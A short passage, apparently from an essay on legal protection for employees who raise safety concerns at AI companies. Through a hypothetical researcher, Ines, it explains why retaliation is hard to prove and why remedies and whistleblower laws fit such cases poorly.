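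Retaliation is usually hard to prove. Suppose the company refuses 60% of all requests for extra computing power, and refuses Ines's next five. That would happen to nearly 8% of researchers by chance. Eight refusals in a row would be much more suspicious, since only 1.7% of researchers would get them by chance, but if she can apply only once a quarter, she will need two years to collect them. Only the company knows how often it refused other people. Other kinds of retaliation, such as not inviting her to a meeting, may leave no record.

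Even if the employee proved her case, the usual remedies would fit it badly. Doubling her back pay gives her nothing if she lost no pay, and a judge can restore her salary and title more easily than her colleagues' willingness to consult her.

These laws also protect only certain warnings. Before the launch, Ines had asked for 2,000 more runs because her estimate was too rough. She couldn't yet say that the model was dangerous or that anyone had broken a rule. If her manager had marked her down for being slow and difficult, she would probably have had no legal protection, even though she was doing what a careful scientist should do.
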